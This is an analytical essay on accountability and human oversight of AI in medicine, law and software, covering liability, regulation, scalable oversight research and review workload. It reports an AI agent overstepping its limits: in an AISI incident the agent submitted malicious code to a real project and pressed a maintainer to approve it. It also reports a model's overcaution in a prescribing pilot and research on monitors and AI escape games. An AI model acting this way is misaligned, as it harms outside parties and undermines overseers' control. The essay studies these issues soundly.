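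If the patient had doubted her result when she got it, she would have needed someone with the power to order another test. The hospital needs such a person for patients who object, but that person has to be involved beforehand only if a mistake could do serious harm before anyone could object. A right of appeal doesn't help a patient who has no reason to doubt a false all-clear, so the hospital also needs another way to find those errors, such as the blind samples described earlier.

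A hospital, developer or insurer can usually pay more compensation than a doctor can. Compensation also doesn't have to depend on finding someone at fault. The United States pays for certain vaccine injuries from a fund financed by a tax on each dose, and claimants don't have to prove negligence.

Blame includes criticism, professional discipline and prosecution. It is fair only if the person could have known better and acted differently. An executive who bought the tool without testing it on the hospital's own patients might meet that standard. When nobody is operating the system, it's often unclear whom to blame. A lawyer quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) wonders whose name a police officer would put on a speeding ticket for a driverless taxi.

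| What the patient wants | Does it need a person in every decision? | Who could provide it or bear it |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | No | Hospital staff, with the developer's help |
| A changed decision | Only if the harm would come before anyone could object | A clinician who hears objections |
| Compensation | No | The hospital, developer or insurer |
| Someone to blame | No | Whoever had control over what went wrong |

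### The case for a named professional

A doctor or lawyer can lose her licence, which gives her a reason to be careful and gives the public a way to remove her if she isn't. She also owes duties to a particular client. Price (2024) points out in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* that most patients would want their doctor to put the patient's outcome first, regardless of the effect on the whole system's accuracy. Some may also feel that a decision by a machine offends their dignity. A patient with a named doctor also knows whom to call when something seems wrong. Price adds that doctors have a self-interested motive for staying in control, because it protects their jobs and prestige.

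Courts already hold lawyers responsible for what AI writes in their filings. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. He had drafted the brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and checked the result for errors with other AI tools. The court fined him $10,000 and held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whatever its source. It refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either.

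Blaming the lawyer seems fair, because he could easily have prevented the mistake. He didn't need to be a better judge of the law than the AI to look up a case and see whether the quotation was in it. The rule would make just as much sense if AI wrote better briefs than any lawyer, as long as it sometimes invented quotations and they were still easy to check.

The case offers less guidance on whether a lawyer should be able to rewrite a superior AI's legal argument, because she could verify the citations, answer to the client and sign the filing without rewriting it. She also doesn't have to bear the financial burden alone. In American federal courts, a law firm normally shares responsibility when one of its lawyers breaks the rule on what a signature certifies.

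### When the reviewer is there to take the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the person nearest to a failure can take the blame for it despite having had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when the aircraft lost reliable speed readings, and the pilots, who had little experience of flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only them ignores the automation that had given them so little practice.

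A doctor can end up in the same position, as in the thyroid case used by Toro-Tobon and colleagues. The AI has flagged a nodule as highly suspicious, but the endocrinologist thinks it is a harmless cyst.

| | She accepts the flag and orders a biopsy | She overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| The nodule is cancer | The patient gets prompt treatment | Treatment starts late, and the doctor may be liable |
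| The nodule is a cyst | The patient has a needless and possibly harmful procedure | The patient avoids the procedure, but the doctor still has to justify her decision and reassure the patient |

Accepting the AI's flag also carries a risk for the doctor. If the biopsy injures the patient, he may ask why she ordered it when she had judged the nodule harmless. But overriding the flag is riskier for her. Suppose 100 flagged nodules look like cysts to her, and 98 of them are. If she overrides all 100 flags, she spares 98 patients a biopsy and delays treatment for 2. Whether that is good for patients depends on how much harm a biopsy does compared with a delay. The doctor, though, could be sued over the 2 delays, with the AI's warning as evidence against her, while the 98 correct overrides only add to her paperwork.

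A doctor who wanted to protect herself would therefore accept nearly every flag. She would catch almost no false alarms and her review would add nothing to accuracy, though the hospital would still have her signature. When the AI clears a nodule that worries her, she probably has an incentive to override it, since ordering an extra test carries little legal risk. The threat of liability could therefore make doctors override AI mostly to order more tests, whether or not patients need them.

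Research cited in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* found that people consistently consider the doctor more liable than the hospital, the vendor or the regulator when care involving AI goes wrong. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this makes doctors the final guarantors of systems whose workings they can't inspect. Their argument is strongest for tools like the thyroid reader, where a doctor can't look up the right answer, and weaker for a chatbot's claim about a drug dose, which she can check in a reference book.

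Ben Green makes a related argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. He argues that the policies depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, with little evidence that people can. In a passage quoted by Wilson and colleagues, he says the policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and escape accountability for the harm. A public agency can defend a doubtful tool by pointing to the official who has the final say, then blame the official when the tool fails. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the job and that the proposed oversight works.

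Green's premise isn't true everywhere. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County corrected many of a faulty tool's scores, though they had information the tool lacked. He is also mostly worried about bad algorithms, and giving official approval to an AI that is more accurate than officials is less of a problem. But even a very accurate AI will sometimes injure people, and they are no better off if the only person they can hold responsible is an official who couldn't have prevented the injury.

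Adding a human reviewer can even take rights away. Wilson and colleagues explain that European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation only when a decision is based solely on automated processing, so an organisation may be able to avoid having to explain its decisions by having someone approve the output. Courts can limit this. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

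The American Medical Association, whose head wants physicians in the loop, released guidance in October 2026 that divides responsibility more sensibly. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* reports that the guidance would assign accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. In the thyroid case, the developer would answer for misleading claims about the tool's error rate, the hospital for giving doctors no time to examine the scans, and the endocrinologist for ignoring a symptom the patient had told her about.

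*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) discusses recommendations by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. They aren't binding, but professional guidance can still affect lawsuits. A doctor who is sued could cite the recommendations to argue that the hospital is responsible. That may reduce the pressure on doctors, but hospitals that can't afford to follow the recommendations would then be more exposed to liability.

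### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
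- stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues list the EU among the bodies that recommend clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Article 14 doesn't require this for most systems, and a human on the loop who can reverse outputs and stop the system might satisfy it. The main exception is AI that identifies people at a distance by their physical features, for example by matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

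None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has postponed them. For uses that the Act lists individually, such as screening job applicants, the start date has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, a group that included medical devices in the original Act, it has moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

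Article 14 also leaves open who compensates an injured person. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, but a newer directive on defective products treats software as a product. From December 2026, when member states have to apply it, people injured by a software defect will be able to claim from the maker without proving negligence.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the law exempts some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, so the thyroid tool would still be a device. The FDA's 2022 guidance, as Price describes it, also excluded software for time-critical decisions and software that gives only one recommendation, because doctors would tend to rely on it. The FDA relaxed this guidance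 in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the doctor can still review the reasons.

The Los Angeles Times column *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), by an emergency doctor who works for an AI company, gives the example of software that warns a doctor about dangerous drug interactions before she signs a prescription. Exempting it from regulatory review makes sense because she can look up the interaction herself. But Price objects that the exemption depends on professionals having the time, training and inclination to evaluate the advice, and that many will simply take the top suggestion. If they do, the software gets little scrutiny from either regulators or doctors, which is a poor result when doctors can't judge the AI's advice.

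### Accountability without reviewing every case

Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease has the longest record of working without a reviewer. In 2018, the FDA authorised a system called IDx-DR, which reads photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary clinic. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year. In the 900-patient trial behind the authorisation, it detected 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the others.

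*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous medical AI as AI that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. Abramoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, so the definition also commits his own company to accepting liability. That liability gives the company a financial reason to find its own errors, and a clinic doesn't have to ask a family doctor to vouch for retinal images she isn't trained to read.

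A randomized trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024) tested the system on 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered AI screening at their diabetes clinic completed it, but only 22 percent of those given the usual referral to an eye specialist had an exam within six months. Of the patients the AI flagged, 64 percent then saw a specialist. The trial supports Price's view that AI may be most valuable where experts are hard to reach, but it didn't test how well the liability promise works when the AI wrongly clears a patient.

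This arrangement suits eye screening unusually well because the AI answers one narrow question, specialists agree fairly well on the answer, and most patients will have another screening before a missed case gets much worse. Prescription renewal involves many more diseases and drugs.

In January 2026, Utah made an agreement letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI checks the patient's identity, prescription record and answers to health questions, then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. An insurer could therefore compensate a patient even if no doctor approved the renewal. But the health law scholar Michelle Mello, quoted in TechTarget's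 *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, found the contract unclear on Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The State of Utah has since told its medical board that updated terms clarify liability.

The board's chairman told ABC News that members learned about the programme from the news (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In April, 11 of the 14 members asked the state to suspend it because renewing a drug safely can require a doctor to reassess the patient. The state refused. Federal law doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

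Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. The AI would have renewed the remaining prescriptions, about 3 percent, even though neither doctor approved them based on the information it had collected. When the AI passed a case to a doctor instead of recommending renewal, the doctor found it overcautious 31 percent of the time.

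After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits. Doctors were still approving every renewal seven months into the programme, so these results describe an AI under human review and can't show how an injured patient would fare once the AI works alone. All the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent evaluation.

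Utah went further in October, when it let the company Nolla Health use AI to write new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Doctors will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10 percent each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Nolla consulted the medical board first, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

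Every prescription will still carry a clinician's name, though by the last stage she might check only one in ten. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the state has only agreed not to enforce some of its own rules, which doesn't protect the company or its clinicians from lawsuits. The clinician could presumably face a claim over a prescription she had no chance to stop, which is close to what Elish warned about. The company could avoid this by naming itself as the responsible party.

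To move to each new stage, Nolla's AI has to agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a patient who shouldn't have the drug. The agreement test makes sense while doctors are the better judges. If the AI were right for 99 patients in 100 and doctors wrongly rejected 6 percent of its correct prescriptions, agreement would be about 94 percent at most, and the AI would fail because of the doctors' mistakes. If the doctors approved everything unread, the AI would score 100 percent. A fairer test would have independent experts settle the disagreements and check a sample of the agreements.

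Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, who disagree about whether doctors should stay in the loop, have jointly proposed a national version of this kind of staged approval. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) proposes licensing AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman describes the steps in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the American medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision in a clinic, as a newly qualified doctor does, with clinicians reviewing its cases.

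If the AI did well enough, it would get a licence for a defined set of tasks in that setting, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone. The licence would last a year or two, and a new federal office would monitor the AI and decide on renewal. Each hospital would have to test the AI on its own patients, pass difficult cases to people and report injuries. Current AI would probably pass the exams easily, so the supervised period and the later monitoring would matter more.

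This would replace the reviewer of each case with a regulator who can withdraw permission and a hospital that has to look for failures. It does less to settle who would pay compensation. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) says that an earlier licensing proposal by Bressman and colleagues would move liability towards developers as AI becomes more autonomous. But *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial on that proposal, treats who would assume liability as unresolved.

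Nobody has tried the national scheme, and disciplining an AI could be harder than disciplining a doctor. When a board suspends one doctor, her patients can usually see another. If a thousand rural clinics with no physicians relied on the same AI, suspending its licence would leave all their patients without care at once, so a regulator might hesitate even with good evidence of harm. Licences limited to particular tasks and clinics would help, because the regulator could withdraw permission where the AI was failing and leave it in use elsewhere.

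## Can people oversee AI that is more capable than they are?

A regulator can suspend an AI's licence, and a doctor can refuse its prescription, but only if someone notices something is wrong. Noticing is harder when the AI is an agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself using tools such as web browsers, email and payment systems. Research so far gives little reason to think people can reliably judge whether a more capable AI has chosen the best course, but they have a better chance of recognising an action they shouldn't allow.

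### From checking answers to overseeing actions

A thyroid reading answers one question, and a biopsy can usually show whether the answer was right. An agent that reorganises a company's records may make hundreds of choices that nobody can mark right or wrong, because nobody knows what the best reorganisation would have been. Some of its actions may also be irreversible. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give deleted files, leaked private data and unauthorised payments as examples of failures. They argue that developers can't test for every such failure in advance, because agents are meant to work without anyone specifying their steps.

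Thousands of copies of one model may also all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas doctors will make different ones.

An agent may also pursue something its users didn't ask for. Accuracy tests are a poor measure of this risk because they measure how often a system answers questions correctly. A model that diagnoses better than any doctor might still alter a hospital's records if that made its task easier, and the hospital couldn't judge from the model's diagnostic score how likely that was.

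A veto can be worth keeping even when a second opinion isn't. A doctor who gives a second opinion may replace the AI's answer with her own, which is probably worse if the AI is the better judge. Someone with a veto can only block what the AI proposes. If she blocks a useful action, it happens late or not at all, and the AI can usually ask again.

Inaccurate human review can still be worth its cost. Suppose an agent asks permission for 10,000 irreversible actions, one of which is seriously harmful. The reviewer has an even chance of stopping the harmful one, and she wrongly blocks 5 percent of the others, or about 500. If each check costs $20 and each wrongly blocked action costs $100, her review costs about $250,000 in total. It pays for itself if the harmful action would do more than $500,000 of damage.

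Companies can estimate most of those numbers, but not the one in 10,000, which no accuracy score shows. The argument also fails when doing nothing is dangerous, as with a patient who has sepsis.

### How AI might help people judge AI

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI whose work they can't fully judge on their own. Most of them use AI to make the judging easier.

An AI critic is a model that looks for mistakes in another model's work. A person then checks whether the mistakes it reports are real. This helps if checking a specific criticism is easier than finding the mistake unaided.

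In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers to a question and attack each other's claims over several rounds. A judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when a capable opponent is looking for flaws in it. Recchia and colleagues point out that debate works only if truthful arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge.

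Another method breaks a task into parts small enough for a person to check, then combines the results. This can fail if the important question isn't in any of the parts, as when GPT-5-mini divided a deceptive conversation about gardening into tasks about weeds and cats.

Developers could also use these methods in a chain. People would check a model a little more capable than themselves, then use it to help check a stronger one, and so on. Recursive reward modelling is a version of this idea in which models that have learned to predict people's preferences help to train more capable models. But the chain fails if any step fails, so if each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, the whole chain has only a 59 percent chance.

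### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate these chances by treating oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent trying to get past it. Language models played both roles in four games:

- In Mafia, villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, the guard judges between two debaters.
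- In Backdoor Code, the guard inspects a program in which the opponent may have hidden a flaw.
- In Wargames, the guard tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping a company's control.

The researchers rated the models in Elo points, as in chess. If the guard's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, then:

guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a guard 400 points behind wins about one game in 11. However, a model 400 points behind in general ability may be much closer in a particular game. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted lines to show how skill in each role rose with general ability. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight with the best number of intermediate steps would succeed against a model 400 points more capable than the first guard.

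| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, opponents hardly do | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

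These figures are alarming, but they are weak evidence about any real system. No people took part, and the opponents were models playing an assigned role. The success rates are also projections. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest opponents didn't win much more than half their games against the weakest guards, so an estimate that guards would lose 90 percent of the time seems to depend on extending the fitted line beyond the observed results.

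The differences between games are probably more useful than the percentages. Where guards gain more from extra ability than opponents do, oversight has some chance of keeping up as both improve, so developers should look for forms of oversight where this is true. Debate seems to be one, but Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions didn't get harder as the models got better, so the stronger judges may just have known more of the answers.

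### People tend to believe the AI

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested 192 human judges on two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The judges were right 55 percent of the time at first and 71 percent after questioning GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. GPT-3.5 was right 75 percent of the time when the researchers asked it directly, so the judges would have done better by copying its answers.

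The participants who first read the AI's arguments for both answers, as in a one-round debate, scored 73 percent. The others scored 69 percent, but the difference wasn't reliable.

In their second experiment, online research made people more confident even in GPT-4's wrong answers. The 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes on each of 48 questions, and half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for how to check its answers. The freelancers with suggestions were right 73 percent of the time, those without were right 74 percent of the time, and GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time.

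Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI output. They also averaged 73 percent, but their scores were much more spread out. Two scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50 and 58 percent. Ten people are too few to prove much, but this is the pattern one would expect if seeing the AI's answer pulls everyone's score towards the AI's own. That would help weak judges and hold back strong ones, and an organisation would presumably want strong judges as its overseers.

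Recchia and colleagues attribute the problem partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. This bias is hard to avoid in oversight because overseers usually know or can guess what the AI has claimed. Someone checking whether a model is trustworthy may well expect it to be, since it is so often right about other things.

In a more encouraging earlier study by Bowman and colleagues, people talking with a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, which would explain some of this. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise,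 a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

Debate has helped human judges in other experiments, but most of these compared it with an AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. A capable model's own best answer is much harder to improve on. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using a scalable oversight method had improved on the best answer of a modern frontier model. The fact-checkers did better when they saw the AI's evidence without its verdict, which suggests that better designs are possible, at least for claims that people can look up.

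### More work than people can read

In software, reviewers are already short of time. A developer or an AI agent proposes a change to shared code in a "pull request", and a colleague traditionally reviews it before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many reviewers.

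| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests in April 2026 than in early 2025, but the total number of pull requests grew faster. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number that reviewers commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

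The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was added, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The lost reviews may have been achieving little, or the damage may take longer to appear, since these measures can miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so others may not see the same results.

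Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, show a similar lack of visible review. In popular projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of agents' pull requests, and agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments. Maintainers may have read some of those changes without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied code from 224 organisations working on AI. For developers running fleets of agents, the share of pull requests that another person reviewed fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. In projects that stayed active throughout, it fell to about 40 percent. These developers' work was getting relatively little review even in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

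People still step in while agents are working. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The agents still depended on people, but this doesn't show that people were catching dangerous mistakes, because an intervention might correct an error or just answer a question.

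Mitchell and colleagues argue that the usual way of supervising agents causes "approval fatigue". An agent keeps asking for permission, the user keeps granting it, and eventually the user stops paying attention to the requests. People who delegate work also lose practice at it, so Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

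This position paper relies partly on users' own reports and research on older kinds of automation. The colonoscopy studies suggest that lasting loss of skill isn't inevitable, and the training loop is possible, but nobody has shown that it is happening. Approval fatigue is easier to believe, since frequent interruptions add to the attention problems that reviewers already have.

The paper's proposed remedies would mostly reduce the number of approvals. An agent could work freely within set limits while software checked anything that didn't need judgment. It could present related actions as one batch, and it would have to stop for explicit approval before a consequential step. Organisations could also give overseers breaks, have them do some work without AI, and plant known errors to check whether they are still paying attention. The paper doesn't test these measures together, and users may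 dislike them, since early evidence suggests that people prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, a person stopped an AI agent from doing something harmful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had run a cybersecurity challenge for agents 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and pressed a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

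AISI doesn't give the maintainer's reasoning, but the situation suited human review well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. She must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the risk, control over her own conduct (she mustn't be exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. A maintainer can normally block a change by withholding approval, knows what the project is for, can read the proposed code and has an obvious reason to protect the project.

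The maintainer also faced an easier question than a doctor who checks a superior AI's diagnosis. The maintainer only had to decide whether this stranger's change belonged in the project, and refuse it if in doubt, which didn't require writing better code than Mythos 5. Refusing a useful change would probably have done little harm.

One refusal can't show how often reviewers succeed, especially since a maintainer who approved malicious code might never find out. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off filters that normally block use in cyberattacks, and it isn't sure whether Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

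The maintainer's refusal also protected only one project. AISI discovered the wider activity when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

### Automated monitoring or human authority?

One response to these problems is to stop asking people to approve individual actions. People would set the rules, and software would monitor everything the agents did and block any action that broke the rules. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "systemic oversight" for a human role that fits this approach. People look for problems across many tasks, then retrain or redesign the system instead of correcting single outputs.

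For routine work, this is much better than asking people to check everything. Software can check the three-hundredth pull request as thoroughly as the first. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

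But rules cover only what someone anticipated. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and didn't expect them to use it against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. An AI monitor might notice things the rules don't cover, but it could miss them, and the results from Engels and colleagues are a reason not to assume that a weaker monitor can contain a stronger agent.

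The alternative is to keep human authority over a few consequential decisions, even if people sometimes refuse a plan that was better than they realised. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends mechanical checks for the many changes and human authority over the few decisions. In its scheme, agents propose and accountable humans decide. A person who has to make five decisions a week can spend hours on each. Even if she can't tell whether the agent's plan is the best one, she can ask whether the action is reversible, whom it could hurt and whether anyone authorised it, because these questions don't require her to be a better strategist than the AI.

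It is hard to choose which decisions to reserve for people. Harm can build up through many small actions that nobody would have thought to send for approval, so if people approve only a few decisions, everything else needs automated monitoring. A person who knows about a decision only from the agent's own summary has little independent basis for refusing it, so she needs access to the underlying records or advice from someone who has checked them.

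The disagreement is therefore about rare, consequential decisions, where the case for keeping a human veto is stronger. If AI developers could reliably prevent agents from doing things nobody asked for, the veto would lose much of its value. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no one has shown developers can do this, and that training AI to please its users isn't the same as training it to be safe.

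A good record would help but would take a long time to build. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 such decisions would be seriously harmful, a company would need about 30,000 independent ones without serious harm. At five a week, that would take more than a century. Companies could reach that number sooner by pooling their records, but if they were all running copies of the same few models, the decisions wouldn't be independent.
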